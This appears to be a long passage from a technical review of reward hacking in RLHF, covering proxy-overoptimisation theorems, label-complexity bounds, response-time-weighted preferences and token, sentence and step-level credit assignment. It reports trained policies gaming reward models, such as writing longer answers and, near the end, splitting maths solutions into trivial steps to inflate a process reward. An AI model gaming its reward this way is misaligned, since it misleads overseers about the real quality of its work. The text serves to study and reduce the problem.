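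The theorem fits chat training badly, although Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that today's AI companies produce. A chatbot can write any text, so if the outcome is just the text, p equals 1 and the bound shrinks to 2.3 bits. The bound becomes large only if the outcome includes things the policy doesn't control, such as the prompt or later events in the world, so the theorem is more relevant to agents.

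The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one storage tip is bad would give no information about a slightly reworded one. A second version allows clusters of outcomes with the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that clustering would hardly help, but their argument covers only a predictable environment in which every outcome in a cluster is equally attainable. Real reward models generalise much more than this. They also start from language models that have already learned a lot about human preferences from ordinary text, without any ratings.

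### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* combines many of these ideas in its Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. The first is compression, which gives different behaviours the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one both get full marks. The second is amplification, in which training pushes the policy towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. The third is co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and come to share blind spots.

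Compression and amplification add little to the theorems. The tie between the correct answer and the friendly one is a case of compression, and Skalse and colleagues' result already explains why ties are unsafe. The survey does add that amplification gets worse as models become more capable, but the evidence on this is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although two sizes are limited evidence.

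The co-adaptation hypothesis makes a prediction that the theorems don't, because they all assume a fixed proxy. If blind spots persist when developers keep updating the evaluator, retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers should help less than Gao and colleagues' formula implies. An experiment could test this, but the survey gives no equation for how quickly blind spots spread or how much retraining would reduce them, so almost any result short of complete success would fit the hypothesis.

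### What limited optimisation can achieve

Useful training is possible even under the most pessimistic of these results. Marklund and colleagues proved what they call Goldilocks' Law: however few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy that, with a limited amount of optimisation, does better than acting without information. In Aouad and colleagues' model, where the qualities of candidate responses are independent normal draws, real gains can grow with the square root of the KL divergence until the information in the preference data is exhausted.

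The covariance formula supports a similar conclusion for language models. If proxy and gold rewards are positively correlated among the original policy's responses to a prompt, the first small amount of optimisation must raise the average gold reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how far such a correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the original policy π₀, and measure all gains in standard deviations under π₀. They proved that

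gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the new policy's average of π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. A policy whose proxy reward has risen by 0.5 standard deviations has then gained at least 0.25 in gold reward. If the proxy has risen by only 0.2, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't promise that training will succeed, but it gives developers a way to check whether it has.

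This result requires weaker assumptions about language-model training than the others do. It allows reward errors of any size on responses that the original policy never produces, provided the new policy never produces them either. The correlation depends only on the original policy's responses, so a developer could estimate it by having experts rate a sample of them. But if the experts share the raters' blind spots, the estimate will be too high.

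Under chi-squared divergence, a policy also can't exploit heavy tails while keeping its divergence small. The policy that wrote one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time had a KL divergence of 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. The two differ so much because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, whereas chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself.

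The choice between KL and chi-squared penalties made little practical difference when Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The original policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, the median score was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs.

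The penalty made more difference in a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the choice of dose did not improve on the original policy's score of −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on changes in how often each combination of patient state and dose occurred raised the score to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the gold reward. For single replies from a chatbot, the two ways of applying a penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.

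## How many labels do whole-response rankings need?

A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit of information, so identifying one of N candidate reward functions takes at least log₂ N comparisons, whatever the training method. Disagreement between raters raises that number. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each contractor would have chosen the more popular response about 84% of the time, and a label would have supplied about 0.36 bits. Ranking more responses at once helps less than the number of pairs suggests. Nine responses form 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking supplies at most 18.5 bits.

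Each comparison provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons contain at most 37.5 kilobytes. That can be enough to train a reward model with billions of parameters because the labels only have to select among judgements that a pretrained model can already represent. The bound rules out very little, since twenty perfect comparisons could in principle pick out one of a million candidate rewards.

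Several groups have tried to prove how many labels training needs, and their results differ but are compatible because the groups made different assumptions about what the label measures, how noisy it is and which behaviour the data cover. Some found that a single label on a whole sequence of actions is nearly as good as a label on every step, while others found that it can be exponentially worse.

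### When a total is nearly as good as step rewards

Most of these theorems concern an agent that takes H steps and earns a reward at each one. For a language model, a step could be a token, a sentence or a stage in a proof. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared learning from the reward for every step with learning from only the total. They proved that, with a fixed dataset, learning from totals requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in H.

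Their method is simple. It fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then passes the fitted rewards to any algorithm that expects step labels. If the total is at most 1, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(R/δ) / n)

where n is the number of labelled sequences, R is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

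Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within a response. Suppose the rewards overrate a warm opening by 0.3 and underrate the storage advice after it by 0.3. Every answer with both would get the right total, but a policy that kept the warmth and dropped the advice would get too much credit. Jia and colleagues showed that such errors must show up in the totals if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state. Once the state is fixed, errors before it and errors after it vary independently, so their variances add. If the advice follows the opening in some sequences but not in others, the error after the opening varies, so some fitted totals are wrong and the regression corrects them.

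This works only for situations the data cover. In Hwang and colleagues' robot example, the data never contained a small red box, so C would be infinite for a policy that reached for one, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

Coverage is also a problem for language models. The state of a language model is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. C is therefore the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of a complete response. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, that ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and the bound on the number of labels rises by the same factor. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition offers no advantage in this setting and expect tighter bounds in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state. They conclude in their abstract that any observed gap between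 outcome and step labels "likely stems from algorithmic limitations", but that claim is too strong for chat models.

The theorem also assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates. It measures the harm from having too few labels, but not the harm from raters making the same mistake or from a reward model that cannot represent what they value.

### What longer tasks cost

A polynomial factor can still be large. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) worked out how large for tasks in which each step earns between 0 and 1. To get within ε of the best total, a learner given only totals needs at most about H⁴C/ε² labelled sequences. For some tasks it needs about H⁴/ε² even with good coverage. For learners given every step's reward, Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of about H³/ε², and they conclude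 that outcome labels add one factor of H.

Part of this growth occurs because a task with twice as many steps also has twice the maximum reward. If the permitted shortfall is a fixed percentage of the maximum, the two expressions grow as H² and H, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of outcome labels but only doubles the bound for step labels.

Comparing two lower bounds doesn't establish the size of the gap, because a lower bound can't show that H³/ε² sequences are enough for a learner with step labels. A rough calculation helps, using the chain from Ren and Xie's proof, which has H steps with two options at each. Suppose the data contain n sequences of random choices, with n well above H, and the noise in each step's reward has a standard deviation of about 1. A learner with step labels can then estimate each option's value to within about 1/√n, so its chosen policy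 loses about H/√n in total. If the learner sees only totals, and their noise has a standard deviation of s, it can use regression to estimate each option's value to within about s/√n, and the loss is about Hs/√n.

| Label | Standard deviation of the noise | Sequences needed for a loss of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for every step | about 1 per step | H²/ε² |
| Total, with independent noise at each step | about √H | H³/ε² |
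| Total, as noisy as its range allows | about H | H⁴/ε² |

Ren and Xie's theorem allows for the noisiest kind of total, such as an all-or-nothing grade that is correct only on average. On this chain, learning from such totals takes H² times as many labels as learning from individual step labels. One factor of H comes from the noise in the grade, and a grader who scored whole answers accurately would avoid it.

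Ren and Xie proved that when a sequence of H steps succeeds only if every step does, any learner may need about 2^H labelled sequences, even if the data cover both options at every step equally well. This is like a combination lock with H switches, where nearly every attempt fails and all failures look the same. To get within an eighth of the best success rate, their bound requires at least 262,000 sequences with 20 steps and 268 million with 30. If a label marked each switch as right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

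A mathematical proof resembles this lock more than an answer about bread does, because one false step can ruin the proof. But a pretrained model doesn't choose each step at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, about 36% of its attempts succeed, which gives a learner plenty of successes to learn from. The exponential bound therefore matters most for tasks that the model can rarely complete at first.

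### Learning while exploring

A fixed dataset may lack the behaviour that matters, so *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose what to try next. It gives an algorithm that learns from total rewards alone in about C′H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate rewards. Here C′ measures how hard the environment is to cover, and the total reward is at most 1. This is about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm needs when it receives a reward for each step.

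The algorithm fits the step rewards and the value of future behaviour together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring using its scores can fail no matter how many attempts the agent makes, because the agent can get stuck in a region where its behaviour never produces the data that would correct the reward model. RLHF normally fits the reward model first, although it starts from a capable policy and doesn't explore the way their algorithm does.

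Chen and colleagues also proved that learning from totals can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards, even in tasks with only two steps. In their example, where the reward function has d dimensions, an agent needs about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, but the number grows exponentially in d with totals.

A total reward can hide much of what the rewards for individual steps reveal. Suppose the first step earns x, and the second earns −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees both rewards always learns x, but one that sees only the total gets 0 whenever x is negative. If x is positive only for actions close to one hidden direction in a space of d dimensions, almost every attempt scores 0, and the time needed to find the direction by trial grows exponentially with d.

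This result is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, because C′ can be very large in such a task. An algorithm given step rewards can avoid this dependence on C′ by exploiting the simple form of the reward function, but one given only totals cannot.

### When a thumbs-up says too little

The theorems so far assume that the learner sees a number. People more often give a binary verdict, and Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, showed that this changes how much finer labels help. They divided each sequence of H steps into m equal segments and gave each segment a thumbs-up with probability σ(x), where x is the segment's total reward. They then bounded the regret, which is the total reward lost over all attempts compared with the best policy. If each step earns between −r_max and r_max, the regret carries the factor

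exp(H × r_max / 2m)

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid it.

The factor comes from the shape of the sigmoid. Suppose H × r_max = 10, and compare a policy that earns the full 10 points with one that earns 9, each spread evenly over the segments. If each complete sequence gets one label, the better policy gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time and the worse one 99.988%. Both totals are on the flat part of the curve, so almost every label is a thumbs-up for either policy. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which fall on the steeper part of the curve.

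The table shows approximately how many labels are needed to tell the two policies apart at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Segments (m) | exp(10/2m) | Thumbs-up rate, better and worse policy | Sequences from each policy | Labels for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 99.995% and 99.988% | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 88.1% and 85.8% | 690 | 3,500 |
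| 10 | 1.6 | 73.1% and 71.1% | 780 | 7,800 |

Dividing the sequence into five segments helps a great deal. Dividing it into ten doubles the number of labels per sequence without reducing the number of sequences needed, because judgments of very short segments are not much better than chance. Du and colleagues' lower bound on regret contains a further factor of √m. Multiplying the two factors gives 148 for one segment, 6.1 for five and 5.2 for ten, so almost all the benefit comes from leaving the flat part of the curve.

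When the learner sees each segment's summed reward instead of a judgment, the number of segments hardly matters. Du and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on regret that both grow as √(HK) over K attempts, regardless of the number of segments m, apart from a logarithmic term. The learner needs an accurate estimate of the whole sequence's reward, and if every step adds independent noise, the noise in that total is the same whether the learner receives one sum or ten. The upper and lower bounds depend differently on the number of states, so they don't rule out the gap on Ren and Xie's chain, where every step is a new state.

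In simulations with 100 steps and up to 100 segments, regret fell steeply as the number of segments rose under binary verdicts, but stayed almost flat under summed rewards. The simulated problems were tiny, with nine states for binary verdicts and three for summed rewards.

### Why comparisons suffer less

Pairwise comparisons also pass through a sigmoid, so they can saturate too. Ren and Xie extended their result to comparisons and report that the main dependence on H survives "up to preference-model constants". The constants are far from harmless. If γ sets how sharply raters respond to a difference in total reward, the required number of comparisons rises by a factor of 1 + 1/α, where

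1/α = 2(e^(γH) + e^(−γH) + 2) / γ²

With γ = 1, this factor is about 300 for a task of 5 steps, 44,000 for 10 steps and nearly a billion for 20. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed, but the constant still grows exponentially with task length unless raters are less sensitive on longer tasks. Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons has a similar exponential factor, which they regard as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

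These factors allow for the worst case, in which the two responses in a pair are as far apart in reward as possible. Comparisons of two good answers are much more informative, because the formula uses only the difference between their rewards. For answers worth 10 and 9 points, the better one wins 73.1% of the time, and about 35 comparisons are enough to show that raters prefer it. With one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per answer, making the same distinction took 220,000 labels for each policy.

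Raters seldom face pairs on the flat part of the curve. If all pairs are equally hard, the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.7 points, where the logistic curve is more than half as steep as at its steepest point. For ordinary chat data, saturation is therefore probably a smaller problem than the noise from irrelevant differences in the example with twenty sentences. Saturation would matter more if developers compared strong answers mainly with very weak ones, because raters would nearly always choose the strong answer and the labels would not show how good it was.

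### Why more labels bring diminishing returns

Aouad and colleagues asked how much a policy can improve with a given number of comparisons. Their model treats the qualities of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation s. A policy that may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, using M comparisons, can then gain at most

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, so it describes how much labels collected for one prompt help with another.

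The proof combines two limits. First, shifting the average of a normal distribution with standard deviation s by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2s²), so if the KL divergence is at most K, the gain is at most s√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than the best labelled response that fits the prompt. The expected maximum of N independent normal draws is at most s√(2 log N) above their average, and here N is about 2pM, the number of labelled responses that fit the prompt.

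The limits are nearly achievable. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes at most M comparisons and reveals their full order, so the policy can pick the best one that fits. With 300,000 comparisons, this would rank about 775 responses. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain is about 1/√2 of the upper limit. The same law holds when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and sometimes choose the worse response.

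Returns diminish quickly when data are the limit. The gain grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. If p is 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the upper limit only from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that the KL budget K should be close to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so the rule can't give an absolute figure, but it does imply that the budget should increase by log 10, or about 2.3, when the number of comparisons grows tenfold.

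In the theorem, exceeding the budget does no harm because the proof's proxy reward is the best possible prediction of quality from the labels. Under such a proxy, the gold reward levels off instead of falling. The warning about overoptimisation therefore depends on evidence from real reward models, which make worse errors.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena. They used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare 300 pairs of responses per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

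For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish much faster than a square root would imply. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin.

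The fitted lines also include an intercept that the theory lacks, so the fourth-power rule may not hold exactly for the measured gains. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the curve shows the combined effect of more labels and more varied prompts. Developers who collect extra labels on the same prompts might see a different curve.

Independence is the model's least realistic assumption, as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, because real reward models generalise between similar answers. If quality depended on a modest number of features a reward model could learn, enough labels would reveal almost the whole reward function, and only the KL budget would limit the gain. The close fit suggests the reward models in this experiment were well short of that point. But a language model supplied the labels, and the team did not train a policy, so it is still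 unknown whether human labels follow the same curve.

### How large datasets compare

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising against them brought little improvement. Above that number, every model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. More training steps did not make up for too little data. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

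Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer labels to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicted other findings at OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

The threshold comes from GPT-3 models from 2022, and some preferences need far fewer labels. CH-Wang and colleagues improved a newer model with 277 A/B choices, though without a separate reward model, and Zhang and colleagues needed only about 500 pairs to instil a bias towards lists. The number of labels needed depends on the preference being taught and how cleanly the pairs show it.

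Open preference datasets usually contain well over 2,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 for summaries alone, and the general-purpose set that Zhang and colleagues used for their reward models had about 71,600. The LMArena collection from which Aouad and colleagues took their prompts contains about 140,000 human preferences. Under the √(log M) law, doubling a dataset of this size raises the best achievable gain by only about 3%. Developers with that much data may benefit more from choosing informative pairs or recording more about each choice.

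### Getting more than one bit from a comparison

A binary choice shows which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength from information that developers can easily record, such as how long the rater took to choose. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. But some raters are faster than others and some texts take longer to read, so one person's two-second choice may reflect no stronger a preference than another person's four-second choice.

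ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, for example those by the same rater. In each group it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. The strength of a comparison is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. An extra item with a fixed strength of 0 goes at the end of the list, which pushes every preferred answer to score above the one it beat. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, gives the probability of the whole order. For a fast comparison with strength a and a slow one with strength b, it is

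e^a / (e^a + e^b + 1) × e^b / (e^b + 1)

If the reward model assigns a strength of 1.7 to the fast comparison and 0.5 to the slow one, the observed order has a probability of 42%. With the strengths swapped, the probability falls to 17%, so training pushes the model towards a larger gap for the faster choice. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same either way, because it is computed for each comparison separately and then summed. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix labels with and without response times.

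The choices in four comparisons give at most 4 bits of information, and ranking the comparisons by strength can add up to 4.6 more bits without any extra work for the rater.

In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the timing. They also report better results for language-model rewards when they used agreement between annotators as the sign of preference strength.

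Needing up to 39% fewer comparisons is useful when human labels are expensive, but by Aouad and colleagues' law it would raise the best achievable gain only slightly. With the full 39% saving, 100,000 comparisons would be as useful as about 164,000 without it, and that gain would rise by roughly 2%.

The simulations also assume that a quick choice reflects a strong preference. But a rater may choose quickly because they are in a hurry, and pick the friendly answer about bread without noticing the fridge tip. ResponseRank would treat that as a strong preference and widen the gap in favour of the wrong answer. Grouping by rater corrects for people who are always fast, but not for someone who reads carefully in the morning and skims in the afternoon. Agreement between raters has a similar weakness, because raters who all miss the same error still agree.

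## Does finer-grained credit reduce reward hacking?

Timing a rater's choice can reveal how strong a preference is, but not which passage caused it. Researchers have tried to address this with "finer-grained" rewards, a term that covers three different approaches. Some methods divide an existing reward model's score among the tokens of a response. Others use ordinary labels on whole responses to train a reward model that scores sentences or short segments. A few collect new labels for particular passages or steps. Only these new labels add information about what people prefer, though the other approaches may help a policy learn more from existing labels.

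If the small rewards given to parts of a response add up to its original score, the best policy is the same as before, including any hacks it relies on. Otherwise, training has a new target, which may remove some hacks and introduce others.

### Dividing a score among tokens

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, give each token the change in score that it causes. The layer that scores a whole response at its last token can also produce a score at every earlier token. The credit for token t is then

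credit(t) = r(response up to t) − r(response up to t − 1)

Suppose a reward model scores the friendly answer about bread as follows, with the tokens grouped by passage:

| Text so far | Score | Credit for the new passage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.1 | – |
| With the warm opening | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| With the explanation | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| With the fridge tip | 1.5 | +0.1 |

The credits add up to 1.4, which is the final score minus the 0.1 for the prompt alone. The intermediate scores cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it does not change which responses are best. Li and colleagues make the same argument for their method. But because the best responses stay the same, a policy trained to the optimum would exploit the reward model's mistakes exactly as before.

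The average update stays the same if each token's multiplier is the sum of all credits from that token onwards. For the first token of the fridge tip, this sum is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1. In general, it is the final score minus the score of the text before the token. That earlier text is already fixed when the policy chooses the token, so subtracting its score doesn't change the average update. The noise can change, because a token no longer shares the credit for everything before it. PPO usually gives nearby rewards more weight than distant ones, so real updates can differ somewhat from this ideal.

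Finer-grained credit is less noisy, which should speed up the learning of hacks as well as real improvements. For example, if a response contains a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 3 points, token-level credit assigns those 3 points to the phrase itself.

Li and colleagues got better results than this argument might suggest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer questions, using a reward model fitted to preferences between whole answers. Ordinary PPO raised the average reward-model score from −0.65 to 1.12, and PPO with token credits raised it to 3.90. GPT-4 preferred the answers from ordinary PPO to the starting model's in 37.5% of comparisons, and preferred the starting model's in 38%. With token credits, the figures were 59.5% and 20.5%. At that point in training, the extra proxy reward came with answers that GPT-4 judged better. But a comparison of finished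 policies can't show whether quality would have peaked and fallen sooner with token credits if training had continued.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide a response's score among its tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each token. This method needs no extra labels. But attention weights are never negative, so in a response with a positive score, a passage that lowered the score still receives positive credit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *S2T-RLHF* that attention may not reliably show which tokens caused the score.

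### Learning scores for sentences and segments

A reward model trained only on complete responses may score incomplete text unreliably. Two groups therefore trained new reward models to score smaller units, still using preferences between whole responses.

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) score each sentence by the change it causes, and then combine the sentences:

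r(response) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Here d₁ is the change in score over the first sentence and w₁ is its weight. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and the formula would reduce to an ordinary reward model. The new model differs from an ordinary one only in its weights, which it learns by comparing the text up to each sentence with the whole response. Because no rater has said which sentence mattered, the weights rest on an assumption about how sentences contribute to quality, though that assumption may be sound.

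Qiu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 64,000 prompts with preference labels. The sentence-level model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It also did better in best-of-n sampling, which uses only each response's total score, so part of the benefit comes from better total scores rather than from assigning credit to the right sentences.

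They then used the reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. Another language model, acting as judge, chose the answers from sentence-level training over those from ordinary training in 58.5% of comparisons, but the figure fell to 51.4% after a correction for length. Most of the apparent advantage may therefore come from the judge's bias toward longer answers, and length bias is one of the best-known targets of reward hacking.

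In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) score segments whose length depends on the text. Their method starts a new segment wherever the language model was especially uncertain about the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The segments that worked best averaged about 10 to 22 tokens. To fit the labels, the reward model averages its segment scores over each response.

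They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft's Phi-3 family with PPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests:

| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
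| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best, and they also beat whole-response rewards with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sentence rewards raised the raw win rate but lowered the corrected one, as expected if the policy had learned to write longer responses without improving them. Qiu and colleagues found a small gain from sentence rewards. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues split text at punctuation, including commas, so many of their "sentences" were only clauses.

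The advantage of segments also depended on details that have little to do with where credit belongs. Yin and colleagues adjusted each reward for what is typical at that point in a response. When they used three simpler approaches, one of which was no scaling, corrected win rates were between 17% and 20%, well below ordinary PPO. They also split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. When they gave each token the full reward instead, the corrected win rate fell to 26.3%.

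One reason scaling matters so much is that PPO adds up the segment rewards, whereas the reward model learned to average them. Suppose one answer has ten segments worth 0.5 each and another has twenty worth 0.4 each. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 8 points against 5. A policy can gain reward by adding mediocre segments, even though the labels never favoured this. Subtracting the typical reward makes an average segment worth zero, which weakens the incentive. The policies trained with simpler scaling wrote longer answers, which is consistent with this explanation.

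Both groups also tried scoring parts of a response with an ordinary reward model. Qiu and colleagues used changes in its score as sentence rewards. The policy trained this way lost 76.5% of comparisons with their own method, while one trained on whole-response scores lost 58.5%. They attribute this to the reward model's errors on incomplete text. Yin and colleagues found that segment rewards from an ordinary reward model left the policy worse than before training, with answers less than half as long. They do not describe taking differences between successive scores. Without differences, the total reward depends on the number of segments, which could explain the short answers. These results make it doubtful that the large gain in *R3HF* would carry over to other reward models and training settings.

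### When credit is too fine

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a preference score too finely can make training less stable. People judge claims, instructions and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express, while a single token often means little. The reward model's score is also a noisy estimate of what people prefer.

A rough calculation shows how noise could become a problem. Suppose a response with a true score of 2 has ten sentences of 20 tokens each. The average contribution is 0.2 per sentence and 0.01 per token. If the scores of incomplete text have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two of them has an error of about 0.14. That is smaller than an average sentence's contribution but 14 times an average token's. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably similar, so this overstates the contrast. The errors also largely cancel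 when training adds up all later credits, but PPO tends to discount distant ones. With the setting that Chen and colleagues use, a surprise 50 tokens later has about 8% of the influence of an immediate one.

The proposed remedy, S2T-RLHF, divides the score among sentences and then allows a limited adjustment within each sentence. To estimate how much a sentence matters, it deletes one word at a time, up to three times, and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression on these changes gives each sentence a vector v, which points in the direction in representation space to which the score is most sensitive.

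The method then borrows a rule from Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide a joint gain fairly. Let M be the matrix of inner products between the sentences' vectors. The algorithm looks for positive numbers b₁, b₂ and so on that satisfy

b_i × (Mb)_i = 1 for every sentence i

and gives each sentence a share of the score in proportion to (Mb)_i. When the vectors are at right angles to one another, this has a simple solution in which each share is proportional to the length of the sentence's vector. Two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 would get 75% and 25%.

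A small network next divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If A is the advantage of the whole response, each token's advantage is

A × [(1 − λ) + λ × (token's share / average share)]

with a cap on the ratio of shares. If λ is 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets 1.5 times the usual update.

This design limits how much noise can distort an update, but also how much the method can reduce hacking. Shares are always positive, so every token is pushed in the same direction as the whole response. In the simple case above, a sentence's share depends on the size of its effect on the score, not on whether the effect is positive or negative. Suppose the reward model had correctly learned to penalise the fridge tip, but the answer still scored well because of its warmth and clear explanation. S2T-RLHF could then reinforce the tip more strongly than a neutral sentence, whereas a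 method based on changes in score would give the tip negative credit.

Chen and colleagues tested S2T-RLHF with several policies and preference reward models. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, S2T-RLHF won 56.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, and ordinary RLHF won 29.8%. The margin was smaller against a method that estimates each token's average contribution to the score (46.3% to 35.6%). They also used a larger reward model to judge a 9-billion-parameter policy on five sets of prompts. S2T-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF on all five but lost to the attention-based method on two.

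The evidence on stability is weaker. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0010 per step with S2T-RLHF and 0.0113 with ordinary RLHF, but the reported variation around both figures is larger than the difference between them. Late in training, S2T-RLHF had moved further from the starting policy than ordinary RLHF. In one run with a high learning rate, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training under both token-level methods, but not under S2T-RLHF. This drop supports the argument about noise, but it isn't reward hacking, because the proxy reward itself collapsed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct a reward model that scores bad responses highly. Their method also makes each training step take about 80% longer.

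### Labels for individual steps

New labels can give a reward model information that it couldn't get from dividing up an old score. The studies by Wu and colleagues and by CH-Wang and colleagues provide encouraging but limited evidence from marked passages in preference training. Researchers have collected far more detailed labels in mathematics, where each step of a solution is usually either right or wrong. A process reward model learns from such labels to judge every step.

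The best-known dataset, PRM800K, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note that its 800,000 human labels cover only 12,000 problems. To avoid the expense of human labeling, they had a 32-billion-parameter language model check each solution step 16 times and used the majority verdict as the label. On 788 steps that they annotated themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

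They then used process reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. This was verifiable mathematics, not preference training, so they could compare the reward with actual accuracy. In one version, the reward for a solution was

0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × verdict on the final answer

The policy learned to split simple calculations into many small steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later. Suppose 3 of the 19 steps are wrong, so 84% are correct. If the policy adds 20 trivial but correct steps, the share rises to 92% with no improvement in the reasoning. The extra steps raise the reward by only 0.03, but GRPO can magnify this difference. When all 16 solutions to a problem receive the same verdict, only the share of correct steps distinguishes them, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized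 advantages.

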